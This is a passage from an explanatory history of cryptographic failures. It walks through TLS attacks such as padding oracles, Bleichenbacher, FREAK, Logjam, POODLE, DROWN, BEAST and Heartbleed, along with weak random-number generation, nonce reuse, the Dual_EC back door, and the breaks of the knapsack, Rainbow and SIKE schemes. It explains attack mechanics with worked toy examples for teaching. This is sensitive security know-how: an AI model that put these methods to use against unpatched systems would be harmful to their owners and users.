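2. The server picks a cipher and returns its own random number and its certificate, which contains its RSA public key.
3. The browser makes up a secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it. Both sides compute session keys from the secret and the two random numbers.
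4. Each side sends a "Finished" message containing an encrypted hash of all the messages so far. If an attacker has altered any of them, the hashes should not match.

The two sides then use the session keys to encrypt their data. They also attach a message authentication code (MAC), a check value that nobody can compute without the key.

### Error messages that leak

Many TLS connections used a block cipher in a mode called CBC, which mixes each block of plaintext with the ciphertext block before it. To decrypt block i, the server computes

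Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁

where P is plaintext, C is ciphertext and D is the cipher run backwards. The last block must be full, so the sender adds padding: one byte with the value 1, two bytes with the value 2, and so on. The server checks the padding after decrypting. Vaudenay, in *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, showed in 2002 that an attacker who can tell whether this check succeeded can read the message.

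The attacker takes the block he wants to read, puts a block of his own in front of it and sends both to the server. He tries different values for the last byte of his own block until the server accepts the padding. The decrypted byte is then almost certainly 1, and he can work out the original byte by XOR:

| | Last byte |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext byte that originally came before it | 11000101 |
| Attacker's byte that the server accepted | 10010111 |
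| Padding byte | 00000001 |
| XOR of all three | 01010011, the letter S |

Recovering the first byte takes 128 tries on average. The attacker then aims for a padding of two 2s to get the next byte, and an eight-byte block takes about 1,024 tries.

TLS 1.0 was partly protected from the attack because the server ended the session after a padding error, so the attacker got only one guess per set of keys. In the version for early mobile phones, the server sent only a warning and continued the session, so that version was fully exposed. A year later, Vaudenay and three colleagues got around the one-guess limit by attacking an email password that the victim's program sent again in every session.

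TLS computed the MAC before adding the padding, so the server had to process the padding before it could check the MAC. Vaudenay recommended the opposite order, which SSH2, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, already used. The TLS designers kept their order and tried to make padding errors and MAC errors look the same. In the TLS 1.2 standard, they acknowledged that a small timing difference remained but described it as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable". Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in 2013, in an attack called Lucky Thirteen. According to the slides of *The Rocky Road to TLS 1.3*, Amazon's repair did not work, and the repair in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, introduced a new padding leak.

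Daniel Bleichenbacher had found a similar leak in the RSA step in 1998. Before encrypting the secret, the browser puts it in a fixed format that begins with the bytes 00 02. Suppose the formatted secret is m and the ciphertext is c = mᵉ mod n, where e and n are the public key. The attacker chooses a number s and sends the server c × sᵉ, which decrypts to m × s mod n. If the server's response reveals that the result also begins with 00 02, the attacker knows that

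2B ≤ m × s − r × n < 3B

for some whole number r, where B is fixed by the length of the key. This confines m to a few narrow ranges. Fewer than one choice of s in 30,000 succeeds at first, but each success narrows the ranges until only one value is left.

The designers again kept the vulnerable method and added countermeasures. According to the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, the first countermeasure stopped the error messages but opened a timing leak, which TLS 1.2 then had to address. The instructions became so complicated that many programmers got them wrong. In *The ROBOT Attack*, Böck, Somorovsky and Young found the old flaw in 2017 on 27 of the 100 most popular domains, in products from at least seven manufacturers. They had made only minor changes to the 1998 attack, such as watching for dropped connections as well as error messages. To demonstrate the attack, they signed a message with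 Facebook's private key.

Böck and colleagues advised website owners to turn off RSA encryption. Only about 1% of connections through Cloudflare, a large web infrastructure company, still used it. One discontinued Cisco product offered no alternative, so its owners could not use it safely. Cisco was apparently still using that product for cisco.com. Other researchers revived the attack in 2019 and 2023 by measuring small differences in how servers' processors behaved.

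### Old options left switched on

SSL's designers included "export" options with 40-bit ciphers and 512-bit public keys because of the same American export rules that limited CSS and WEP to 40-bit keys. The United States relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers kept offering these options in case an old browser needed them.

In March 2015, researchers announced a downgrade attack called FREAK. The attacker sits between browser and server and changes the browser's list of ciphers so that it asks for export RSA. The server replies with a 512-bit key, signed with its regular key. The browser should refuse the 512-bit key because it never asked for one, but a bug made many browsers accept it. Factoring the key cost about $100 by then, and the attacker could often do it in advance because many servers reused the same key until they restarted. He can then decrypt the secret the browser sends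 and compute the session keys. The Finished messages should reveal that he changed the list, but he can forge them with the same session keys.

Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) found that when the FREAK attack was announced, 36.7% of servers with certificates that browsers trusted offered export RSA. A week later, 6.5% did. Adrian also reports that 18% of page loads were vulnerable in a test of browsers visiting the team's website. Some of the vulnerable loads came from Firefox, which did not have the bug. Antivirus software had probably intercepted those connections and replaced Firefox's encryption with its own.

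Logjam, announced that May, attacked Diffie-Hellman key exchange, the main alternative to RSA encryption, and needed no bug in the browser. In this exchange, the server chooses a secret number a and sends the browser a prime p, a number g and the value gᵃ mod p. The browser chooses its own secret number b and replies with gᵇ mod p, and both sides can then compute gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper would first have to recover a or b, which is impractical if p is long enough. The server signs the numbers it sends, but in these versions of the protocol its signature did not cover the choice of cipher. An attacker could therefore request the export version from the server and pass its 512-bit prime to a browser that had asked for the ordinary version.

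Most of the work of breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime. After a week of preparation for one prime, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) could break each connection that used it in under a minute. Among the million most popular domains, 82% of those offering the export version used the same prime, which came with the Apache web server. They estimated that a government could do the same for a 1024-bit prime. Breaking the most common such prime would let it eavesdrop on 17.9% of the top million secure sites, including those that had never offered export ciphers.

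The POODLE and DROWN attacks exploited old versions of the protocol that were still supported. If a connection failed, many browsers tried again with an older version, so a POODLE attacker could block the first attempts until the browser fell back to SSL 3, which checked only the last byte of its padding. The attacker then used a script on another page to make the victim's browser send requests to, say, the victim's bank. The browser attached a cookie, a value by which the site recognised a logged-in user, to each request. The attacker copied an encrypted block of the cookie over the padding block, and about once in 256 requests the server accepted the altered message, which revealed one byte of the cookie. A 16-character cookie would take about 4,096 requests. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, saw no reasonable way to repair SSL 3.

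DROWN, published in 2016, used SSL 2 to attack people whose browsers did not support it. The attacker recorded modern TLS connections, then sent altered versions of their encrypted secrets to a server that still accepted SSL 2 and had the same RSA key. The server's responses, together with a search of 2⁴⁰ export keys, gave the attacker the information needed for Bleichenbacher's attack. For about $440 of computing, the attacker could decrypt one in 900 recorded connections. Although 17% of secure web servers accepted SSL 2, 33% were exposed because many shared a key with another machine that accepted it, such as a mail server.

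| Attack | Announced | Old option | Share of trusted sites exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| POODLE | October 2014 | SSL 3 | 98% |
| FREAK | March 2015 | Export RSA | 36.7% |
| Logjam | May 2015 | Export Diffie-Hellman | 3.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | SSL 2, or a key shared with it | 22% |

The POODLE figure, from Censys' *The POODLE Attack and Tracking SSLv3 Deployment*, is an upper limit because it counts every site that supported SSL 3, including any that did not use CBC with it.

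### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

BEAST, demonstrated by Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo in September 2011, attacked a sound cipher in an ordinary mode. CBC needs a starting value for the first block of each message, and TLS 1.0 used the last ciphertext block of the previous message. An attacker could therefore see this value, V, before the browser used it. To test a guess G for an earlier block Pᵢ, he got the browser to encrypt G ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ V. The browser combined this with V, which cancelled, and produced

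E(G ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁)

where E is the cipher. This equals Cᵢ only if the guess is right. Guessing 16 bytes at once would be hopeless, but the attacker could shift the cookie so that each block contained only one unknown byte.

The predictable starting value was harmless until web scripts let outsiders choose what the browser encrypted. Dougherty (2011), writing for the CERT security response centre, dates the first public report of the flaw to February 2002, more than nine years before the practical break. TLS 1.1 had already corrected the flaw, but few sites and browsers used it, as the continued interest in TLS 1.0 workarounds shows. ImperialViolet's *Chrome and the BEAST* (2011) stressed that Duong and Rizzo had not claimed to find a new flaw.

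A year later the same pair published CRIME, which exploited compression. Compression shortens text by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones. If the cookie begins "session=7" and the attacker's script adds "session=7" to a request, the compressed request is slightly shorter than with "session=8". Encryption hides a message's contents but usually not its length, so the attacker can find the cookie one character at a time by comparing lengths. Turning off compression in TLS stopped CRIME, but websites also compress their pages before TLS encrypts them, which allows a similar attack. Sheffer, Holz and Saint-Andre (2015) wrote in *Summarizing Known Attacks on Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram TLS (DTLS)* that they knew of no way to stop it within TLS.

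The attacks on CBC pushed many sites towards RC4, the stream cipher that had failed in WEP. RC4 needed no padding, and Vanhoef and Piessens (2016) note in *All Your Biases Belong To Us* that it was the only widely supported alternative. At one point about half of TLS connections used it. But some combinations of bytes appear in RC4's keystream slightly more often than they would by chance. This reveals almost nothing about a message sent once, but a browser sends the same cookie with every request. In 2013, researchers estimated that an attacker would need about 14 billion encryptions of a cookie to recover it. Vanhoef and Piessens reduced this to 1.2 billion, which a browser could produce in 75 hours, and their demonstration took 52 hours. Sites that had chosen RC4 to avoid BEAST had to replace it too.

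### A missing length check

Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a bug in OpenSSL's code, not a flaw in the ciphers or the design of the handshake. TLS had an optional "heartbeat" feature that let one computer check whether another was still connected. The first sent a short piece of text and stated its length, and the second returned the text. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct, so an attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to that byte in the server's memory. This could include passwords or the server's private key.

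The flaw had been in OpenSSL for two years. Two days after the announcement, 11% of secure sites among the top million were still vulnerable. Thieves could exploit the flaw without intercepting anyone's connection, and within days someone had used it to steal about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

Other programming faults were just as basic. Sheffer and colleagues note that the standard web library in Python 2 did not check certificates by default. Cloudflare's *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)* attributes most such faults to a lack of testing and describes flaws in the protocol as harder to solve. Programmers can correct one library in a day, but a change to the protocol has to work with everyone else's software.

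### What TLS 1.3 changed

TLS 1.3 removed RSA encryption of the secret, CBC, RC4, compression and the export options. All its ciphers combine encryption and authentication in one operation, so a server rejects an altered message before looking at any padding. The server's signature now covers the whole handshake up to that point, including the browser's original list of ciphers. An attacker who changes the list can no longer hide the change by breaking a weak session key.

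The designers of TLS 1.3 also asked for attacks on it before publication. The slide deck *TLS 1.3* contrasts this with the usual practice of publishing a standard first and analysing it later, when defects are hard to fix. By 2016 researchers had produced at least three security proofs of working drafts. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks and can prove that none exist within the model. While studying the tenth draft, they found that a planned feature for identifying users later in a connection would have let an attacker impersonate a user. The designers corrected the flaw. *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) describes the four-year process, which ran to 28 drafts, as unprecedented.

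These proofs had the same limit as those for WPA2. In 2002 Vaudenay's padding attack broke a mode of encryption that had a security proof, and even recovered part of the key, because the proof did not consider error messages. In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found a similar gap in the proofs for TLS 1.3, which assumed that no device would use a key arranged in advance both as client and as server. They showed that a device that did so could be tricked into connecting to itself instead of its partner. Ordinary websites were not affected because they identify themselves with certificates.

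No one has yet published a practical attack on the TLS 1.3 handshake between an up-to-date browser and a website. The problems have come from how servers are set up and programmed. If a server also offers the old RSA encryption with the same key, an attacker may be able to use Bleichenbacher's method to forge the signature that TLS 1.3 requires, but only if he finishes while the browser is waiting. In July 2025 the developers of Apache corrected a fault in how their server resumed TLS 1.3 sessions. In some configurations, the fault let a user with a certificate for one restricted site get into another on the same server. The weaknesses that AI companies reported in December 2026 may matter more, because TLS 1.3 depends on public-key cryptography.

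### Repeated failure, or strength through attack?

The argument for calling this a failure is that the designers had been warned so often. BEAST exploited a flaw that had been known for nine years, and ROBOT one that had been known for nineteen. Vaudenay explained in 2002 how to order padding and authentication, but TLS did not adopt that order until 2014, and then only as an optional extension. Each time, the designers preferred a patch that kept old software working.

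The more favourable reading is that TLS has a long list of breaks because it is public, valuable and easy to test. Anyone could scan the whole internet for FREAK, and most of the trusted sites that were vulnerable fixed the flaw within a week, whereas users of TETRA radios had no such help. The length of the list also makes the harm look greater than it was. Most of these attacks required control of the victim's network and thousands or millions of requests, and the researchers who discovered DROWN had no reason to think anyone had used it.

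Both readings are partly right, but public attacks were not enough by themselves to strengthen the protocol. For most of two decades they led to patches, some of which created the next flaw. The large improvement came when the designers were willing to remove the parts that kept failing, which they could identify from the earlier attacks. TLS 1.3 has now had eight years of the same scrutiny, which may be too short to expose its flaws, since SSL 3 was 18 years old when the POODLE attack forced its retirement.

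## How can bad random numbers undo strong cryptography?

TLS connections, like most of the other systems described so far, depend on secret numbers generated by a computer. An attacker who can guess those numbers can compute the user's key without attacking the cipher. A 128-bit key gives 128 bits of security only if all 2¹²⁸ values are about equally likely. If a faulty program can produce only a million different keys, the attacker has to try at most a million, even though each one is 128 bits long.

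Computers follow fixed instructions, so they can't create randomness by calculation. Instead, a program collects something unpredictable, such as the exact timing of key presses, and uses it as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short seed into as many random-looking bits as the program needs. The generator always produces the same bits from the same seed.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal a bad seed. Suppose a program picks one of a million seeds and hashes it to make a key. Each key looks random, passes statistical tests and encrypts messages correctly. To notice the problem, a tester would have to read the code or compare enough keys to find a duplicate. Finding a duplicate takes about 1,200 keys, by the birthday calculation, and few testers generate that many.

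### Seeds an attacker could guess

Netscape's browser made its SSL keys from a seed that nobody outside the company had examined. Ian Goldberg, a PhD student at Berkeley, began looking into it in August 1995, after someone on a mailing list suggested it (Goldberg 1995, *Netscape's RNG*). Netscape would not release the details, so he and David Wagner, another PhD student at Berkeley, worked them out from the program itself. Their paper *Randomness and the Netscape Browser* reports that the Unix version built its seed from the time of day and two process IDs, the numbers an operating system gives to running programs.

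Anyone with an account on the same computer could look up the process IDs. An eavesdropper could also tell to the second when a connection began, leaving only the microseconds to guess, which had one million possible values. The eavesdropper could check each guess against a number that the browser had made with the same generator and sent unencrypted. Trying all million seeds took 25 seconds on a workstation.

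The American version of the browser advertised 128-bit security, but an attacker without an account on the computer faced at most 47 unknown bits. Searching them all at that speed would have taken about 110 years. But one of the two process IDs was often 1, and the computer's mail program could reveal a number close to the other. If that left 100 possible combinations of the IDs, the search would have taken 42 minutes.

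Netscape had released its first browser in December 1994, so the fault had lasted less than a year. Jim Bidzos of RSA Data Security said Netscape had declined his offer to review the product before its release. In a message quoted by May (1995) in *Re: netscape's response*, Jeff Weinstein, the engineer who had since taken over Netscape's security code, admitted that he had not thought to examine the seeding. Goldberg and Wagner concluded that only outside experts reading the source code could catch such mistakes.

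The case of Debian, a popular version of the Linux operating system, shows that publishing the code isn't enough. In September 2006 its developers changed their copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library that later suffered from Heartbleed, because a checking tool had flagged it for reading memory before anything had been stored there. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *When Private Keys are Public* (2009) that the change stopped the warnings but also stopped OpenSSL from mixing any seed data into its random number generator. It still mixed in the length of the data, which an attacker could predict.

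Only the process ID still varied from one run to the next, and it had 32,768 possible values. With three types of computer and three variations in the software, there were 32,768 × 3 × 3 = 294,912 possible RSA keys of each size. An attacker could generate them all in hours or days and then look up any public key, an 8,192-bit one as easily as a 512-bit one.

Luciano Bello, a Debian developer, discovered the fault in May 2008, 20 months after it was introduced. In *I discovered the Debian OpenSSL bug* (2024), a blogger says they found it nearly a year before Bello and did not report it. Keys that people had already made with the faulty software stayed weak after it was corrected, and some people had copied those keys to other systems. Yilek and colleagues found that 30% of the affected web servers in their survey still had weak keys almost six months later. Heninger reports in *Random number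 generation done wrong* (2017) that a 2013 scan found 31,111 machines using the weak keys for remote logins.

### Keys that share a prime

Factoring a single RSA key is hard, but if two keys share a prime, anyone can find it with Euclid's method for greatest common divisors. Take two toy keys, 11,413 and 12,827. Divide the larger by the smaller, then keep dividing the last divisor by the last remainder:

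| Division | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 12,827 ÷ 11,413 | 1,414 |
| 11,413 ÷ 1,414 | 101 |
| 1,414 ÷ 101 | 0 |

The last remainder before zero, 101, is the shared prime. Dividing each key by 101 gives its other prime (11,413 = 101 × 113 and 12,827 = 101 × 127), so both keys are broken. For real 1024-bit keys the calculation takes about 15 millionths of a second.

Properly generated keys should never share a prime, because there are so many primes to choose from. In 2012, two teams checked whether any keys did. One was Arjen Lenstra's group in Lausanne, which the EFF helped to notify the owners of affected servers. The other scanned the whole public internet and described its results in *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012).

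Heninger and colleagues had 11,170,883 different RSA keys, and comparing every pair would have taken 30 years. They used a faster method that in effect finds the largest divisor each key shares with the product of all the others. This took 1.3 hours on a rented machine and cost about $5. They found 2,314 shared primes, which let them break 16,717 keys. Those keys protected 64,081 web hosts, or 0.5% of the total.

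Nearly all of these hosts were routers, firewalls and similar devices, which typically make their keys the first time they are switched on. They have no keyboard and often no disk, so there is little unpredictable activity to draw on. In one experiment, the team simulated such a device by disabling some of Linux's sources of randomness, then started it 1,000 times. A login server would have read the same supposedly random numbers every time.

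This explains identical keys, but some keys shared only one prime, which the team traced to the clock. OpenSSL mixed the current time, in whole seconds, into its generator while it was making a key. Two devices that started in the same state produced the same first prime, but their second primes differed if the clock reached the next second at slightly different points in their searches. This was worse than producing identical keys, because an outsider can compute both private keys from two public keys that share just one prime, but can't compute either from two identical public keys.

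IBM's remote management cards had a different fault. All 576 that the team found had keys made from the same nine primes, which can be paired in only 36 ways.

Forty-one manufacturers had sold devices with breakable keys, so the problem has no single start date. None of them could easily have noticed it by testing a few units. Ordinary websites were hardly affected, because only two of the broken certificates came from authorities that browsers trusted, and both had expired. Developers later corrected Linux's random number generator, as Hastings, Fried and Heninger note in *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices*. In yearly samples of 10 million RSA keys, the number that shared a prime with another key fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to about 1,200 in 2021, according to Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*.

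### Two signatures with one nonce

A well-made key can still be exposed if its owner signs with bad random numbers. The signature scheme DSA and its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, need a new nonce for every signature. Unlike the nonce in Wi-Fi encryption, this one must also stay secret.

Let x be the private key, k the nonce and h the hash of the message. A signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The first depends only on the nonce and on public values, and the second is

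s = (h + xr) ÷ k

The arithmetic wraps round at a public prime, but the algebra is the same as for ordinary numbers. If the owner signs two messages with the same k, the r in both signatures is also the same, so anyone can spot the repeat. Subtracting the two equations removes x:

s₁ − s₂ = (h₁ − h₂) ÷ k

The attacker knows everything here except k, so he can calculate both secrets:

k = (h₁ − h₂) ÷ (s₁ − s₂)

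x = (s₁k − h₁) ÷ r

For example, suppose r is 5, the hashes are 10 and 4, and the values of s are 15 and 13. Then k = (10 − 4) ÷ (15 − 13) = 3 and x = (15 × 3 − 10) ÷ 5 = 7. The calculation is just as simple with numbers hundreds of digits long.

Sony used ECDSA to sign software for its PlayStation 3 console, which was meant to run only software that Sony had signed. On 29 December 2010 a group of hackers called fail0verflow presented this derivation at a conference in Berlin, in *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues). They had used another programming error to extract some of the console's decryption keys, and then found that Sony's signatures reused nonces. In a newsgroup thread started by Grieu, one contributor relayed an observation that each of Sony's keys seemed to have its own fixed nonce, as if the nonce were part of the key.

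The PlayStation 3 had by then been on sale for four years, and no other recent console listed in the hackers' slides had gone unhacked for so long. The hackers' explanation was that the console had originally let its owners run Linux, so hobbyists had little reason to attack it until Sony withdrew the feature.

Heninger and colleagues found the same mistake on the internet. They used repeated nonces to recover 281 private keys, which 105,728 machines were using for remote logins. In most cases, two different machines had started in the same state, generated the same private key and later chosen the same nonce. The Debian fault had a similar effect, because signing with a sound DSA key on an affected computer was enough to expose the key.

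A signer can compute each nonce from the private key and the message instead of choosing it at random. PuTTY, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, did this, but its method produced 512-bit numbers and one type of key required 521-bit nonces, so the first nine bits of those nonces were always zero. In 2024 Fabian Bäumer and Marcus Brinkmann of Ruhr University Bochum showed that about 60 signatures were enough to recover a private key of this type. The fault had been in PuTTY's public source code since 2017.

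### Certified chips with predictable primes

The German company Infineon makes chips for identity cards, passports and laptops. In 2017 researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed that Infineon's software library chose RSA primes from far too small a set. Nemec, Sys and colleagues stress in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that the fault was in how the library used random numbers, not in the random number generator.

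Every prime had the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where k and a are random and M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, depending on the length of the key. The designers probably wanted speed. A number of this form is never divisible by any of the primes in M, so the chip wastes less time testing candidates that turn out not to be prime.

A small M, such as 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 = 210, shows how this method loses randomness. A large prime chosen at random can leave any of 48 remainders when divided by 210, but the powers of 65537 leave only 12. With the real M for a 512-bit key, the library used about 2⁶² of the 2²¹⁶ possible remainders. Each of the key's 256-bit primes had only 99 bits of randomness.

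In 1996, Don Coppersmith showed how to recover a whole prime from half of its bits. Nemec and colleagues adapted his method. Guessing a gives the remainder, which serves as the known part of the prime. They also found a smaller number to use in place of M, so there were far fewer remainders to try. Factoring an ordinary 2048-bit key is still far beyond anyone's ability. At the prices of the time, factoring an affected one would cost at most $40,305 in rented computing, and an affected 1024-bit key at most $76. The average cost would be half as much.

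The library had been in use since 2012 at the latest, so the fault lasted at least five years. During that time, products containing it passed evaluation under the American standard FIPS 140-2 and the international Common Criteria. The researchers worked out the formula without seeing the code, after noticing odd statistics in a large collection of keys exported from the chips. They argue that certification made matters worse by awarding extra points to designs that are hard for an attacker to obtain, because this secrecy also kept out people who might have reported the flaw.

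In a sample of about 130,000 Estonian citizens, 55% had identity-card keys with the flaw. State officials had found no evidence of identity theft by November 2017, according to *ROCA* (2017). The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February and waited until October to announce it, which gave the company's customers some warning.

### A generator with a possible back door

Dual_EC is a random number generator that NIST standardised after the NSA championed it, CIO reports. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Given a point Q and its multiple sQ, nobody knows a practical way to find s.

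The standard specifies two points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s, outputs most of the horizontal coordinate of sQ, and then replaces s with the horizontal coordinate of sP. Suppose somebody knows a number e for which P = eQ. He can rebuild the point sQ from the output and multiply it by e:

e × sQ = s × eQ = sP

That gives him the generator's next secret, from which he can compute all its later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each coordinate, so he has to try up to 65,536 possibilities. For everyone else, finding e is as hard as finding s. But whoever chose the points could have picked e first and used it to compute one point from the other.

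In 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that Dual_EC's output was measurably different from random bits. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft described the possible back door. NIST did not advise against using Dual_EC until September 2013, after press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA knew e, but the design gave users no way to rule it out.

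Juniper Networks used Dual_EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments used to encrypt traffic between their offices. In 2013 Juniper said this was safe because it had chosen its own Q and passed the output through a second generator. In December 2015 it announced it had found unauthorised code in the firewalls' operating system. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann, a German security consultant, compared versions of the software and found that someone had changed Q.

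Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2016), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, concluded that anyone who knew e for the new Q could decrypt the traffic just by listening. Juniper's second generator gave no protection because a programming error kept it from running. The firewalls had been open to this kind of attack since 2008. In 2012 the intruder only had to replace a few constants, and because the firewalls worked normally afterwards, the change went unnoticed for about three years. Juniper declined to give further details, so outsiders don't know whether anyone had been reading the traffic through the original Q.

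## Can years of expert scrutiny miss a fatal flaw?

Sony and Infineon misused sound mathematics. Other public-key schemes failed because the mathematics itself was weaker than their designers believed, and outsiders sometimes took more than ten years to notice. Researchers broke two of these schemes in 2022, after experts had examined them for years in a government contest to choose new standards.

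### An easy problem in disguise

In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published one of the first public-key schemes. It relied on the knapsack problem, which is to find which numbers in a list add up to a given total. With 100 numbers, the size they suggested, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Mathematicians had proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means a fast method for it would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. No such proof exists for factoring, the problem behind RSA, so in this respect the knapsack problem looked like a safer foundation.

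Some lists are easy, however. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, 30, each number is larger than the sum of the earlier ones. To make 46 you must use the 30, because the others add up to only 26. That leaves 16, so you must use the 14, and then the 2.

The owner of a key keeps an easy list secret and publishes a disguised version. Here she multiplies each number by 17 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 61, which gives 34, 51, 58, 55, 22. To send her the letter S, which is number 19 in the alphabet or 10011 in five bits, a sender adds the public numbers that line up with the 1s:

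34 + 55 + 22 = 111

The owner multiplies 111 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17 because 17 × 18 is one more than a multiple of 61. Dividing the result by 61 leaves a remainder of 46, which she decodes as 10011 using her easy list. An eavesdropper has only the 111 and the public list.

Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, broke the scheme in 1982. He exploited the fact that the owner's multiplication turns every public number into a fairly small one:

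| Public number, b | 18 × b | Times 61 goes into it, k | Remainder | k ÷ b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 612 | 10 | 2 | 0.2941 |
| 51 | 918 | 15 | 3 | 0.2941 |
| 58 | 1,044 | 17 | 7 | 0.2931 |
| 55 | 990 | 16 | 14 | 0.2909 |
| 22 | 396 | 6 | 30 | 0.2727 |

The fractions in the last column all lie just below 18 ÷ 61 = 0.2951, and the smallest remainders give the closest fits. An attacker can therefore look for any value, not necessarily the owner's, that lies just above a fraction with each public number as its denominator. The pair 23 and 78 (23 ÷ 78 = 0.2949) turns the public list into 2, 3, 8, 17, 38, which is also easy. It turns 111 into 57 = 38 + 17 + 2, which gives 10011 again.

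In a full-sized key, the fits for the smallest private numbers are too close to be likely by chance, and a handful of public numbers is enough to find the right region. Shamir searched for that region with a method for solving whole-number inequalities that Hendrik Lenstra had devised in 1981, three years after the scheme appeared. Merkle paid him a $100 prize and offered $1,000 to anyone who could break a version with several layers of disguise. Ernest Brickell won the $1,000 in 1984 by breaking a 40-layer version in about an hour on a Cray supercomputer.

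The general knapsack problem is still hard, but that result concerns the hardest lists of numbers. Users of Merkle and Hellman's system published easy lists that had been disguised to look hard.

### Rainbow

NIST opened its contest for post-quantum schemes in 2016 and named three signature schemes as finalists in July 2020. One was Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt had published in 2005. Its public key is a set of quadratic polynomials, and a signature is an input for which they output the hash of the message. The smallest version in the contest's second round had 64 polynomials in 96 variables, each of which could take 16 values.

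Such equations are normally very hard to solve. The owner can solve them because she knows a change of variables after which some of the unknowns, called oil, are never multiplied together. Here is an equation with one ordinary unknown, x, and one oil unknown, y, in which only remainders after division by 7 count:

x² + 3xy + 2y = 6

If she picks x = 2, this becomes 4 + 8y = 6, which has no squares. The solution is y = 2. With a real key, she picks all the ordinary unknowns at random and solves simple linear equations for the oil unknowns. Rainbow did this in two layers, which made it more compact than an older scheme called Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar (UOV).

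The owner's secret amounts to a hidden set of inputs for which every public equation gives zero. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* (2022), Ward Beullens, then at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, showed how to find one of these inputs. He picked a random input and used it to derive 64 linear equations from the public key. Because of Rainbow's second layer, about one time in 16 some hidden input satisfies all 64. When one does, the attacker can use the linear equations to eliminate 64 of the 96 unknowns, then solve the quadratic equations in the remaining 32. The attacker can then quickly recover the rest of the key. The whole attack took 53 hours on average.

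The finalist version was slightly larger than the one Beullens broke on his laptop, but his method beat every earlier attack at every submitted size. NIST dropped Rainbow that July. UOV has no second layer, so this attack does not work on it.

Rainbow had been public for nearly 17 years, since 2005, but much of the serious progress in attacking it came from one person, Beullens, in the last two. Few people had found the design easy enough to understand, so in 2020 Beullens published a simpler description of Rainbow and UOV, hoping that more people would try to attack them. The same paper also made the smallest finalist version about a million times easier to break, though breaking it was still impractical.

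### SIKE

SIKE, another candidate in NIST's contest, let two people agree on a secret key. It came from a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo published in 2011, and its public keys were very short, at 330 bytes in the smallest version. It used a vast network of elliptic curves connected by isogenies, which are maps that carry the points of one curve to another. In the smallest version, two users, Alice and Bob, proceeded like this:

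1. Both started from the same public curve. Alice took a secret walk of 216 steps through the network, and Bob took one of 137 steps, with about three choices at each.
2. Each published the curve where the walk had ended. Each also published where the walk had carried two agreed points, because the other person needed these to continue.
3. Alice repeated her walk from Bob's curve, and Bob repeated his from Alice's. They ended at equivalent curves, which gave them the same key.

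An eavesdropper who knows only the start and end of Bob's walk faces about 3¹³⁷, or 2²¹⁷, possible routes, and nobody knows a practical way to find the right one. But in SIKE she also sees the two extra points. In 2017 Christophe Petit used such points to break unusual versions of the protocol, in which one walk was much longer than the other, but his method did not work on SIKE.

On 30 July 2022, 25 days after NIST selected SIKE for further study, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven released an attack that broke it. The attack used a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. Two elliptic curves can be glued together into a more complicated object, and a chain of maps leads from it to other objects of the same kind. Kani worked out when the last object in the chain splits back into two elliptic curves.

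Castryck and Decru used this as a test. The attacker guesses a step of Bob's walk, builds the matching chain from the published points and checks whether the last object splits. If it splits, the guess was right and she moves on to the next step, so she needs a few hundred tests rather than 2²¹⁷. As with Enigma's plugboard and the CSS registers, a huge number of keys gave little protection once an attacker could check part of the key separately.

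The attack program found a key for the smallest version of SIKE in about an hour on one processor core, and for the largest in about 21 hours. It also solved a reduced version for which Microsoft had offered a $50,000 prize. Within weeks, other researchers had extended the attack to any starting curve, and SIKE's designers advised everyone to stop using it.

### How many people had attacked SIKE?

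A year before the break, Craig Costello, one of SIKE's designers, marked the protocol's tenth anniversary with a paper called *The Case for SIKE*. He argued that the best attack using ordinary computers had hardly improved in that time, and he announced Microsoft's prizes. He was right, but nobody had tracked how many people had tried to improve the attack or what methods they had used.

Much of the published analysis covered how much computation a search for Bob's route would take, which is the natural basis for choosing a key length. Only a small group had followed Petit in studying the extra points. Castryck and Decru's attack on those points also required knowledge of glued curves, which few cryptographers had. The two researchers knew about these curves because they had earlier tried to build a hash function from them. Jao told Ars Technica that the attack used mathematics from the 1990s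 and 2000s and that somebody could have noticed it at any time. He added that cryptographers, including himself, did not know as much mathematics as they should.

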